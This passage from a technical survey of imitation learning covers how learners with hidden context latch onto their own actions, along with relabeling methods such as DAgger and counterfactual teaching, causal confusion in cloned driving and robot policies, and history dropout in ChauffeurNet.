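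### Where the learner gets stuck

Latching seems to set in when the learner's pull outweighs the negative signal it produces. Each pull counts 36 to 1 as evidence for the arm, so the signal outweighs it only if more than 97% of signals are correct. If the expert pulled the right arm only half the time, each pull would count 4 to 1, and signals would need to be correct more than 80% of the time. Near these thresholds, a small change in the accuracy of the signals or the expert turns a learner that abandons a wrong arm into one that never does.

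Swamy and colleagues found such sharp phase transitions when they varied both error rates. They ran each learner for 2,000 pulls and averaged over 100 trials. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in neighboring ones. In one failing setting, it kept pulling its first arm and so was right in only a fifth of the episodes. The on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting except a flip rate of exactly 50%, where the signals carry no information.

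The off-policy learner succeeded over a wider range of flip rates when the expert was less accurate. Swamy and colleagues connect this to the visit ratio C in Spencer and colleagues' bound. An expert who makes more mistakes produces runs that look more like the learner's.

The runs that Ortega and colleagues print show latching. Their expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time, while the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A learner that treated its own pulls as the expert's therefore counted each pull as 6-to-1 evidence that the arm was best, and each missing reward as only 3-to-1 evidence against it. In one run of 20 pulls, this learner chose arm 3 nineteen times and won five rewards, although arm 1 was best. It settled on the best arm in one of its three runs. The learner that discounted its own pulls did so in all three of its runs,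 after more exploration. Three runs per learner are too few to measure how often each settles on the best arm, but the larger experiment points the same way.

These learners know the rules of the bandit and calculate their posteriors from those rules rather than training a neural network, so neither a shortage of demonstrations nor a weak model can explain the failure.

### Relabeling removes the false evidence

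To learn the right posterior from data, a policy needs examples in which its own actions come before the expert's answer. Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure called counterfactual teaching. The learner predicts what the expert would do and then samples an action of its own, which determines what happens next. The expert, who knows the context, then reveals the action it would have taken. The training loss penalizes the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability and includes no penalty for the action the learner took.

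In these runs, the learner's first pull is unrelated to which arm is right, so a model that predicts the expert's labels accurately has to ignore the pull and rely on the signal. DAgger collects labels in the same way but also keeps the original demonstrations, so its correction is gradual. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of expert runs and learner runs with random first pulls. Among histories that begin with arm 1 and a negative signal, arm 1 is right in 34%. With nine learner runs for every expert run, the share falls to 14%, close to the correct 10%.

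Ortega and colleagues stress a difference in purpose. DAgger addresses distribution shift, and its advantage shrinks if the student can predict the expert's actions exactly. With a hidden context, cloning stays biased however expressive the model is and however much data it gets. Spencer and colleagues' claim about unlimited data still stands, since it requires the learner to observe every relevant variable. (Whether the copycat problem as a whole is a causal one is a separate dispute.)

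Recorded demonstrations cannot supply the missing examples. If the expert pulled arm 3 in a recording and the learner wants to try arm 1, the recording doesn't show what signal arm 1 would have given. Switching to a recording where the expert pulled arm 1 doesn't help, because arm 1 was probably right in that episode. Ortega and colleagues leave this as an open problem and say that any solution needs assumptions about what the hidden context might be.

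### Matching the expert's average

A learner that starts without the context will make early mistakes that the expert doesn't. Swamy and colleagues therefore ask whether it can match the expert's average reward per step as the episode grows longer. They define the average imitation gap as the expert's average reward minus the learner's, and prove two bounds on its limit:

- for on-policy learners like DAgger, the gap is at most H · ε_on;
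- for off-policy learners like behavioral cloning, the gap is at most the sum of ε_off(t) over all steps t.

Here ε_on is the error that remains late in the episode, measured on the learner's own runs, and ε_off(t) is the error at step t on the expert's runs. H limits the harm a single mistake can do if the expert takes over afterwards, much like u in DAgger's bound.

The on-policy gap shrinks to zero when a long enough history identifies the context, some available policy can use that history, and mistakes can be undone. Swamy and colleagues call this result asymptotic value equivalence. In the bandit, ten wasted pulls out of 2,000 lower the average reward by at most 0.005. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't limit the number of serious errors in a short episode.

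The off-policy bound adds up all the errors, including the early ones that a hidden context makes unavoidable. A loose bound doesn't prove that a method fails, so Swamy and colleagues add an example with a cliff. At step t, the learner steps off with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate shrinks toward zero, yet its chance of still being on the cliff after T steps is only 1/(T + 1). The bandit is better evidence of what latching does, because the cliff example has no hidden context. No policy can recover from the fall either, so H is as large as the episode length and the on-policy guarantee would also be useless.

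Swamy and colleagues conclude that a learner must interact with its environment to be sure of avoiding latching. They therefore doubt that methods using only recordings, such as those Wen, Chuang and their colleagues developed for the copycat problem, can have strong guarantees.

They also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed, drawn at random for each episode and known to the expert. In HalfCheetah, the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. In Ant, it could see the target only after the first 200 steps. Cloning and DAgger each trained one policy on the current state and another on the last five states and four actions. With the history, cloning earned less reward in both tasks, while DAgger did not decline sharply and eventually predicted the expert's actions better than it did without the history.

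These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of self-delusion. In HalfCheetah, DAgger had 180 labeled runs on top of the 25 demonstrations that cloning received, so it also had more chances to learn to recover from ordinary mistakes. After step 200 in Ant, the learner could read the target directly and no longer needed to infer it from its history. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), a study of experts with extra information, also found that on-policy imitation outperformed off-policy imitation.

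### Language models that continue their own mistakes

A language model learns from text whose writers knew things that the text doesn't state. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell." The guess then becomes part of the model's input. In the training data, a person who named an author usually knew the name, so the model treats its guess as informed and repeats it with more confidence. As in the bandit example, the model should infer the context from the user's words but not from its own. Using its own words as evidence matters little if the user's words already make the context clear.

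Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how earlier errors affect later answers. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to add the next word's number to a running total at each turn. They then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers scored each update separately, so a wrong total carried forward didn't count as a new mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a clean record but also got worse with a faulty one.

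Self-delusion is one possible explanation. A page full of wrong sums usually comes from someone who is bad at sums, so it is reasonable to predict more wrong sums. The hidden context would then be the writer's competence. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task rather than continue the text, or that each turn started afresh because the record left out earlier reasoning. Deleting the history also reduced the effect of earlier errors in models that don't reason first.

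In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B number a long series of records. Partway through, Serval raised one of the model's recorded numbers by ten. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, it returned to the correct number within two steps in all 20. This is weaker evidence of self-delusion, since a person keeping a tally would also add one to the last number written down. Serval makes no claim about the mechanism.

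Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own outputs together with what happened next, which requires no expert. They tested this on a game in which the player flips 15 switches, one per turn, to open a padlock. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five change from game to game, and only the expert knows them. A small model trained on the expert's games was far too confident that its own moves would open the lock. Retraining it on its own games, with failures marked as failures, lowered the measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The result of each attempt is essential, since a model that relearns from its own text alone will, Ortega and colleagues warn, only confirm its delusions.

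Yet the share of padlocks the model opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected its predictions but didn't teach it to try the 32 possible settings of the last five switches. The expert never needed to search this way, so its games contain no examples of it.

### An expert who never has to search

Expert labels have the same limitation. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the player has to discover by trial and error. The other three need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give a penalty of 2 each, and the good door changes every episode. The expert knows which door is good and opens it at once.

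Of the three doors, one gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2. An imitator that can't tell them apart learns to open one at random, for an average reward of −2/3, although entering the code would earn 1. More labels don't help, because the expert's answer in any state is to open the good door, which the imitator can't identify. In the experiments, which included DAgger, imitation earned −0.59.

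Weihs and colleagues prove that, in general, when several situations look the same to the student, the best imitation is the average of what the teacher does in them. They call the difference between this policy and the teacher's the imitation gap. The on-policy learner in the bandit also averages, in effect by drawing a context at random from its posterior and acting as the expert would if that context were the true one. This works in the bandit because every pull is informative and risks little, but in the doors problem the learner cannot recover from its first wrong guess.

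Another example from Weihs and colleagues takes place in a corridor, with the player in the middle and the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only one cell ahead, so its best imitation is to step left or right at random until it reaches an end. If each end is ten cells away, this random walk takes about 91 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 for picking one direction and turning back if the goal isn't at that end.

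A self-deluded learner might do better here. After one random step to the right, it would treat that step as evidence that the goal was on the right and keep going, which is how a sensible search begins. Correct relabeling trains the learner not to treat its own step as evidence, which removes its only reason to keep walking in one direction. But if the self-deluded learner reached the wrong end, it would be in a situation that no demonstration contains.

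In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020), the player has to get to the other side of a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice. The expert knows where the patch is and walks across safely. The trainee copies the crossing but can't see the patch. Its average reward is −26.6, while walking around the lake would give 4. In a second task, pressing a button reveals where the danger is. The expert already knows and never presses it, so the trainee also skips the button and heads straight for a possible goal. Its reward is −54, while pressing the button first would give 2.

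### The same objective with less knowledge

An agent that shared the expert's objective would press the button. Treat the objective as a reward function, and let p(c | h) be the probability of context c given the history h. The imitator takes action a with probability

π(a | h) = Σ_c p(c | h) · π_E(a | c)

where π_E is the expert's policy. An agent with the expert's objective picks the action that maximizes

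Σ_c p(c | h) · Q(h, a, c)

where Q is the total reward it can expect in context c if it takes action a and then continues with only what it can observe. The imitator averages the expert's actions, while the other agent averages the consequences of its own. No expert presses the button in any context, so the imitator's probability of pressing it is zero whatever it believes. For the second agent, the button is worth its cost because it makes the next choice better.

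Warrington and colleagues give a driving example in which a child may run out from behind a parked truck. The expert knows whether the child is there, and slows down if so but otherwise drives at the speed limit. The trainee, which has only a front camera, learns to approach fast and brake when the child appears, which may be too late. A driver as careful as the expert who couldn't see behind the truck would slow down every time, but in every run without a child, this would be an error according to the expert's labels.

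Warrington and colleagues therefore change the expert. Their algorithm, A2D, alternates between training the trainee to imitate the expert and adjusting the expert so that the trainee earns more reward. The expert gradually learns to act in ways that make sense given only what the trainee sees. A2D found the best policy in both gridworlds and avoided collisions in the truck scenario, though it learned more slowly there than plain imitation.

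If the expert can't be changed, the learner can imitate it selectively. In Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, a second policy trained purely by imitation shows where the learner can reproduce the expert's actions. The learner mostly imitates in those situations and mostly learns from reward elsewhere. ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 in the four-door game. In a simulated navigation task, it reached the goal in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 76.7% for imitation alone and 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone. In a harder task, finding a named object, it did far better than imitation but slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Like reinforcement learning, ADVISOR needs a reward function, which the expert's labels don't provide.

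The problem has returned in the training of language models to reason. Robert and Qader (2026) review on-policy self-distillation in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. In this method, the teacher is a copy of the student that has also been given the solution. It scores the student's own attempts, so the training is on-policy, but a teacher that has the answer has little reason to favor exploring or checking. Robert and Qader cite losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) compares a stronger teacher given only the problem with the same teacher given both the problem and the solution. Both versions improved the student, but the one with the solution led to shorter reasoning and lower scores.

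A teacher that knows the solution can still help a weak student. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) starts from points where a model's reasoning has gone wrong and compares continuations chosen with and without knowledge of the solution. With that knowledge, success rose from 57.4% to 63.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the differences for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were too small to be reliable.

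An expert that uses more hidden information performs better but is harder for the student to imitate. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) therefore limits how far the informed expert's choices may depart from those of an expert without that information. A driving instructor could do something similar by slowing down at every parked truck, even when she knows nobody is behind it.

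## Targeted interventions to find what the expert responds to

De Haan and colleagues try to identify the input that misled the policy. They train a policy for every set of inputs that the expert might be using, then run targeted interventions to find the right set. In a targeted intervention, the researcher sets or masks chosen inputs, or runs policies that use different inputs, to learn which inputs cause the expert's action. An engineer who uses DAgger doesn't need to know which input misled the policy, because the new labels eventually make copying raise the training error more than it lowers it.

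### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a thought experiment in which an engineer trains two models to imitate a driver from video filmed inside the car. Model A receives a picture of the windshield and dashboard, and model B receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only model B can drive. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake when the indicator is on.

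The indicator displays the previous action, so model A is a copycat. If the indicator is on in a recorded frame, the driver pressed the brake a moment ago and is probably still pressing it. On the road, the model doesn't brake until the indicator comes on, which only happens after it brakes, so it drives past the pedestrian who made the original driver stop.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, where a cloned policy fails because it misidentifies which inputs cause the expert's actions. The pedestrian is a cause, but the indicator is a nuisance variable, an input that correlates with the expert's action in the demonstrations without causing it.

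### Observing a value and setting it

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates its use with a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects how slippery a pavement is. The season influences both the sprinkler and the rain. If the farmer looks only at days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, most of them may be summer days with little rain. If she runs it for ten minutes herself, regardless of the season, summer days are no longer overrepresented.

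The notation p(s | d) means the probability of slipperiness s on days when the farmer observes sprinkler time d. When she sets the time herself, the probability is p(s | do(d)). In the graph, the do-operator deletes every arrow into the variable she sets, which here is the arrow from season to sprinkler.

In the car, p(brake | indicator on) is high. To estimate p(brake | do(indicator on)), someone would wire the indicator to a separate switch, turn it on at random and watch the driver, who would still brake for pedestrians. De Haan and colleagues treat any shift in a policy's inputs as an intervention. Under this treatment, a policy that matches p(A | do(X)), where X is the full set of inputs and A is the expert's action, will be robust to such shifts.

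Let G* be the expert's true graph and Ĝ the learner's, each with arrows from some of the inputs to the action. By their Proposition 1, if the learner's model is faithful and gives the same p(A | do(X)) as the expert for every X and A, then Ĝ = G*. Faithful means that the graph represents every conditional independence in the distribution, so every input with an arrow to the action has some effect on it.

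The proof uses the fact that once someone sets the inputs from outside, an input can be associated with the action only through its own arrow. The same inputs make no difference in both models, so the models must have the same arrows. Without faithfulness, a learner could draw an arrow from the indicator to the brake, give it no effect, and match the expert with the wrong graph. The proposition shows that matching the expert requires the correct graph, but a policy with that graph can still respond badly to the correct inputs.

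Statistical methods can sometimes recover a causal graph from recordings alone. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The inputs were two causes, the car's state variables, and one nuisance variable, the previous action. The causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. A standard method measures how much of this information remains once the previous state and action are known. Only 0.013 and 0.019 bits remained for the causes and 0.027 for the nuisance variable, so the test would have rejected all three as causes.

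The test fails because the previous state and action already determine the car's current position. That position therefore adds no information even though the expert acts on it, which violates faithfulness. A goal that stays constant throughout a run causes the same problem. The researcher therefore has to intervene, setting the inputs from outside to break their link with the past.

### One network for every choice of inputs

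With n inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. Thirty inputs give about a billion. De Haan and colleagues avoid training a billion policies by representing a graph as a list G of n zeros and ones and giving this list to a single network:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means that the network receives each input multiplied by its entry in G, so a zero masks the input. The network also receives G, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish a masked input from one whose value is zero. For each training example, the procedure draws a random G, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the unmasked inputs. After training, an engineer can switch to any of the 2ⁿ policies by changing G.

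This training happens once, on the demonstrations. The interventions that follow only select a G and don't change the network's weights. They can therefore discard a shortcut, as DAgger can, but unlike DAgger they can't teach the policy to recover from situations that no demonstration covers.

### Asking the expert where the candidates disagree

The version that uses expert queries works as follows:

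1. Run the candidate policies with randomly drawn graphs and collect the states they reach.
2. Score each state by D(X) = E_G[KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))], the average distance between each candidate's action probabilities and those of the whole mixture.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest scores.
4. Draw a graph, measure how far its policy departs from the expert's answers, update a simple model of which graphs do well, and repeat.
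5. Return the graph that this model rates highest.

The simple model has one weight per input, with p(G) ∝ exp⟨w, G⟩, where ⟨w, G⟩ is the sum of the weights of the inputs included in G. Linear regression finds the weights. The printed pseudocode fits them to the loss itself, so it needs a minus sign to favor the graphs with the smallest errors. The search estimates n weights instead of comparing 2ⁿ graphs, but it assumes that each input helps or hurts by the same amount regardless of which other inputs the policy uses. This assumption is wrong when two inputs carry the same information, because the policy then needs only one of them.

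The traffic light example shows why this takes so few queries. One candidate uses only the color of the light, and another uses only the previous action. They agree at a red light with the brake on but disagree when the light is green and the car is still braking. The procedure therefore sends that state to the expert, who answers "throttle." Even if the first candidate misreads one frame in twenty, a single answer favors it 19 times out of 20.

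DAgger needs enough new labels to outweigh the original demonstrations, which favor copying. With 100 demonstrations like the original one, copying makes 100 errors and following the light makes about 500. Each new label from a green light adds one error to copying and a twentieth of an error to following the light, so DAgger needs 422 such labels before copying has the higher training loss. That number grows with the number of initial demonstrations, while the selection method still needs only one or a few labels.

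### Scoring the candidates by reward

Sometimes no expert is available, or it would be wrong to put a human driver into the situations a half-trained policy reaches. The second algorithm replaces the expert's answers with the total reward of each run. It draws a graph from p(G), runs the corresponding policy for one episode, records the reward, refits the weights and draws again. Graphs that resemble earlier successes come up more often. After N episodes, it returns the most probable graph.

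The method needs only one total reward per run, not a reward for each step. But it has to run every candidate policy, including those that ignore pedestrians, so it is limited to simulators and tasks where failure does little harm.

### Results on five tasks

De Haan and colleagues deliberately created the problem in MountainCar, the one-legged MuJoCo robot Hopper and three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the learner's input included the expert's previous action, which the Atari games displayed as a small number in a corner of the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the previous action or, in the Atari games, the screen was left unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or failed altogether. In Pong, they fitted held-out demonstrations better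 but played worse.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both algorithms found the true causes and left out the previous action. Scoring by reward brought the policies close to those trained without the nuisance variable after tens of episodes. Scoring by expert queries closed only part of the gap, but it needed few queries and led to higher rewards than DAgger did with the same number. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its runs from the expert's, also did well on Hopper but took about 1,500 episodes.

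Single pixels in an Atari picture are not sensible candidates for causes, so De Haan and colleagues first trained a network, a β-VAE, to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, with a penalty that encourages each number to describe a separate feature of the scene. Searching for the causes by reward then produced a policy that performed as well as the one trained without the nuisance variable on Pong and UpNDown, and it helped on Enduro. Random masking without the search, a form of dropout, helped only on UpNDown.

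To check what the search had found in Pong, they replaced the supposed nuisance values with random ones and turned the result back into pictures. The number in the corner changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

Expert queries did not work on Atari. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to expert agreement being "an imperfect proxy for true environmental rewards." Agreement could be misleading in Pong, for example, because the exact movement of the paddle hardly matters while the ball is flying away. A candidate can therefore agree with the expert on most frames and still miss the ball, which lowers its total reward.

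### When causes and nuisances share an input

The search can only keep or drop whole inputs. De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on MountainCar by applying a fixed random rotation to the three inputs, so each new input mixed the car's state with its previous action. After 20 expert queries, the reward was −165 with the mixed inputs and −140 with the unmixed ones. After 30 episodes of scoring by reward instead, it was −145 with the mixed inputs and −137 with the unmixed ones.

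In the benchmark of Wen and colleagues, the robots received joint positions at two successive moments but no separate record of the last action, so information about that action was mixed into the positions. They tested the targeted-intervention method on only four of the six tasks, because the observations in Ant and Humanoid had too many dimensions, and allowed it 100 interactions with the environment.

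| Task | Plain cloning, two observations | Search over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 ± 83 | 145 ± 55 |
| Reacher | −64 ± 4 | −68 ± 6 |
| Walker2d | 592 ± 124 | 474 ± 134 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 ± 60 | 714 ± 132 |

The method did worse than plain cloning on all four tasks, though only on Hopper was the gap large relative to the variation between training runs. Wen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the compression step, which failed to separate the features of these observations.

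Better compression might not be enough, because the walker needs its earlier joint positions to work out how fast its leg is moving, and the same positions reveal what it just did. Dropping them to remove the shortcut would also remove the information about speed. De Haan and colleagues had added the previous action as a separate input, which is the easiest case for a method that looks for inputs to remove.

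### Is the fault causal?

Spencer and colleagues deny that these tests involve confounding, which occurs when a hidden common cause links two variables. De Haan and colleagues had named the previous state and action as the common cause, since they affect the current inputs and, through those inputs, the expert's next action. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner can observe all of these variables. In that case, p(a | do(s)) = p(a | s), so the learner can get the same answer from recordings as from an experiment. They therefore attribute the failures to distribution shift, caused by too little data or a model that can't represent the expert's rule.

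They also repeated the experiments with better optimization and different models, and plain cloning got reasonable results. On the standard version of MountainCar, cloning scored −107.8 and the expert scored −99.6. On the standard version of Hopper, cloning scored 3,258 and the expert scored 3,554. In some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, more demonstrations eventually overcame the nuisance variable, which supports the same conclusion.

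Spencer and colleagues are right about confounding in the strict sense. If the driver responds only to pedestrians, she is equally likely to brake in frames with a pedestrian whether the indicator is on or off. A learner could discover this by comparing those frames, but it would need some with a pedestrian and an unlit indicator, which occur only at the moment she starts to brake. If the recordings contain no such frames, p(a | s) is undefined there, and more recordings of the same kind won't define it. Someone can still create the situation and ask her what she would do. Two rules that fit unlimited recordings equally well can therefore predict different actions under intervention, even with no hidden variable.

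Imperfect perception makes the problem worse. Suppose the camera reports the wrong color in one frame out of twenty. Over the 60 red steps of the demonstration, the previous action is always "brake" and the camera reports green about 3 times. At step 61, the light is green, the previous action is still "brake," and the camera reports green with probability 0.95. So when the camera reports green and the previous action was "brake," the driver accelerates in only 0.95 of 3.95 cases, or 24%. A policy that learns these frequencies perfectly and takes the more likely action will never pull away. More demonstrations like this one would not change this percentage.

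The learner now sets the previous action to "brake" at every step, regardless of the light. The light is green 40% of the time, so a report of green is correct with probability 0.38/(0.38 + 0.03), or 93%, and the car should go.

If the camera is at fault, the true color is a hidden context, and Spencer and colleagues accept that the causal account applies. If the camera is fine but the network is too weak to read its pictures, they would call the model misspecified. The numbers are the same in both cases, but a better network would fix only the second fault, so the dispute has some practical importance. There is also some agreement, since Codevilla and colleagues observe that telling causes from correlates requires either an explicit causal model or demonstrations on the learner's own states.

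A hidden variable can also mislead a policy without any feedback from its own actions. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate a four-legged robot that walks through a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot faces, but the learner has only a compass, whose reading depends on both the direction and the wind. In the original wind, four ordinary imitation methods did about as well with the compass as without it. When the wind changed after training, the methods with the compass never reached the goal in the medium-sized maze, while those without it succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 88% for the expert.

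Relabeling in the original wind would probably not have helped, because the compass would still have tracked the direction the expert steers by. But the researchers decided to drop the compass based on a causal graph they supplied themselves, so the experiment shows the value of knowing the graph but not how to find it. The benefit also shrank on harder tasks. For a humanoid robot in a large maze, cloning succeeded in 8% of runs without the misleading sensor and 5% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

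Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a shortcut that they say no amount of data removes. They freeze a large robot policy and train a small network to correct it. During a human takeover, the small network should output the human's action minus the large policy's intended action. If the small network receives that intended action as an input, it can cancel the action exactly and must then learn the human's whole action from scratch. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary cloning.

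In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the frozen policy succeeded in 57.5% of trials. The correcting network raised this to 95% when it received only the size of the intended movement, but lowered it to 40% when it received the full action. The equivalence holds for any amount of data, but the damage depends on having a small network and few takeovers, since a large network trained on many takeovers would clone the expert well. Spencer and colleagues could count this case as an example of the problem they describe. Guo and colleagues consider these problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning" under either name.

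### Setting only the initial state

Besides demonstrations, both algorithms of de Haan and colleagues need either an expert who answers questions or a reward. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) only needs control over how each demonstration starts.

In the middle of a run, almost every variable correlates with every other because they share a past. The first step has no past, so the only common influence is whatever random process set up the run, and the researcher removes its influence on the starting state by drawing that state at random. If an input then correlates with part of the starting state, the state must have affected it.

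The method tests each input in turn. It looks for a state variable, such as the position of a cart, that is statistically related both to the input at the first step and to some expert action within the next H steps. If it finds none, it masks the input permanently. The number of tests grows with the number of inputs instead of doubling with each added input, and a test over a thousand demonstrations takes milliseconds.

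In the first task, a version of CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and a square in the corner of the picture ranges from green to red depending on the last action. At the first step there hasn't been an action, so the color is unrelated to the cart and the pole. A β-VAE compressed the picture into three numbers, one of which captured the color, and the test masked that one. In the second task, Reacher, a red dot showed the last commands to a two-jointed arm. On both tasks, the masked policy did much better than plain cloning and nearly as well as a policy whose designers had covered the misleading corner by hand. Some gap remained on Reacher, probably because the compression hadn't fully separated the dot from the rest of the scene.

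Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given enough demonstrations, the method almost surely never masks an input that the expert uses. The proof assumes that:

- the expert's rule doesn't change over time;
- the expert uses only inputs that reflect the underlying state;
- the expert reacts to an input within H steps;
- the probability distributions involved are smooth.

They also prove that whenever the method finds the correct mask without randomizing the initial state, it also finds it with randomization, and in some systems it finds the correct mask only with randomization.

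The test would not remove the shortcut in the inertia problem, which relied on the car's speed. Speed is part of the car's state and good drivers do respond to it, so the test would keep it. The researcher also has to know the state variables and be able to start the expert from any combination of their values, which is easy with a simulated cart but dangerous with a car on a road.

### Later versions of the search

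Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, apply the reward-scored search to a modern robot policy, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts a sequence of actions at once. They argue that the features needn't be disentangled and search over the 153,600 numbers that an ordinary image network produces. In the demonstrations, a simulated two-armed robot passed a red cube from one hand to the other while six other cubes lay on the table, and in the test those six cubes were gone.

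| Policy | Successful transfers without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, trained on varied numbers of extra cubes (best setting) | 91% |
| Search, with a random mask | 48% |
| Search, with the selected mask | 82% |
| Search, with no mask | 2% |

With the extra cubes present, ACT succeeded 89% of the time and the new method 96%. Even a random mask produces much of the improvement, so training on masked features seems to help by itself. The 2% is less informative than it looks because the network had almost never received all its features at once during training.

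The search probably did not identify the true causes. Determining 153,600 weights separately would take at least as many episodes, so it more likely found one of many masks that work. The proof that disentangling is unnecessary also does not account for the drop that de Haan and colleagues measured when they rotated the inputs. The nuisance in this task is scenery that never moved during training, so success here is weak evidence that the method would stop a policy from copying past actions.

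Other recent methods use different evidence of what matters. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of a human demonstrator's gaze to direct the policy's attention to relevant parts of the picture. This requires no experiment, though people also look at things they don't act on. *CofactVLA* (2026) deals with robots that are given written instructions but respond to familiar objects and layouts instead. It computes a second prediction with the instruction masked and uses it to reduce the influence of the picture alone. The designers already know that the instruction should matter, so they don't have to search for the cause.

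*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) replaces one piece of a trained policy's input at a time with its average over the training data and measures how much the output changes. Like Lee's input swaps on the drone, this method intervenes on the learner. It can show that a policy depends on the brake indicator, but establishing that the driver doesn't requires separate evidence.

### What the expert uses and what the expert wants

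A causal graph shows which inputs affect the expert's action, but not how. For example, it has the same arrow from pedestrian to action whether the driver brakes for pedestrians or steers toward them.

Expert queries tell these two drivers apart because the answers are actions. But if every query concerns an ordinary red light, a driver who stops to avoid collisions and one who stops to avoid fines give identical answers, and the search returns the same graph and policy for both. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns what actions to take without understanding why, but "why" there means which features matter, for instance that the human was reaching for the cup and the bowl beside it was irrelevant. Interventions can identify those features without showing what the human wanted the cup for.

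Scoring candidates by reward uses information about the objective that expert queries don't provide. At the traffic light, a reward for crossing the junction favors the candidate that follows the light. A reward that only penalizes collisions gives the copycat a perfect score because it never moves, so it does at least as well as the candidate that follows the light. The expert's answer at the green light is "throttle" under either reward. A badly chosen reward can therefore select the shortcut that the search was supposed to remove.

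The reward gives the policy little information. It only selects one of 2ⁿ policies, all trained to imitate, which conveys at most n bits, or 30 in Pong. The selected policy contains no estimate of the reward to use in a new situation. De Haan and colleagues had also trained their experts by reinforcement learning, so they already had the experts' reward function, which an engineer with a human expert lacks.

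## Hiding the history during training

The searches described so far need an expert to question, a reward, or control over the starting state. An engineer who has only recordings may still know in advance which input the policy is likely to copy, and she can hide that input during part of the training. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale did this at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in *ChauffeurNet* (2018).

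Their network learned from about 26 million examples, or roughly 60 days, of expert driving. It receives top-down images of the scene drawn by a separate perception system, rather than camera pictures. These images show the lanes, stop signs, traffic lights, intended route and recent movements of other road users. Another image shows the car's own path over the last eight seconds as a trail of points. The network uses these images to predict the car's next ten positions, and a controller converts them into steering and braking.

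The trail of the car's past positions makes copying easy. In the recordings, a driver near a stop sign is usually already slowing down, so the points in the trail bunch together. A network could learn to stop only when the points are bunched. When it drives, its own trail shows no slowing, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased the trail from a random half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. On those examples, the network can predict the stop only from something else in the scene, such as the stop sign. The researchers call this past-motion dropout. It is a form of history dropout, which randomly removes past observations from the input during training.

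### One policy for both cases

De Haan and colleagues also masked inputs at random during training, but they then selected one mask and kept it on while the policy drove. With dropout, the engineer trains a single policy to cope with a missing history but gives it the full history when it drives, so the policy can still use the shortcut.

In the traffic light example, copying the previous action makes 1 error in 100 steps, and following the light makes 5. Suppose the engineer hides the history in half the examples. A network that copies when it has the history and follows the light when it doesn't will average 3 errors per 100 steps, while a network that always follows the light will average 5. The training loss is therefore still lower for the network that copies whenever the history is present, and on the road the history is always present.

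Dropout can help anyway. Without it, copying leaves so little error that training barely teaches the network to use the light. With it, the network has to learn to use the light in the half of its examples where the history is hidden, and because the same weights handle both halves, it may use the light in the other half too. ChauffeurNet's trail is also convenient because a car that has stood still for eight seconds leaves a single point, which looks the same as an erased trail. A car stuck at a green light would therefore give the network an input that, in training, mostly came from moving cars.

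### When the task needs the history

Wen and colleagues tried dropout on their six simulated bodies by hiding the earlier joint positions. The table compares the rewards from dropout, plain cloning and an adversarial method they developed.

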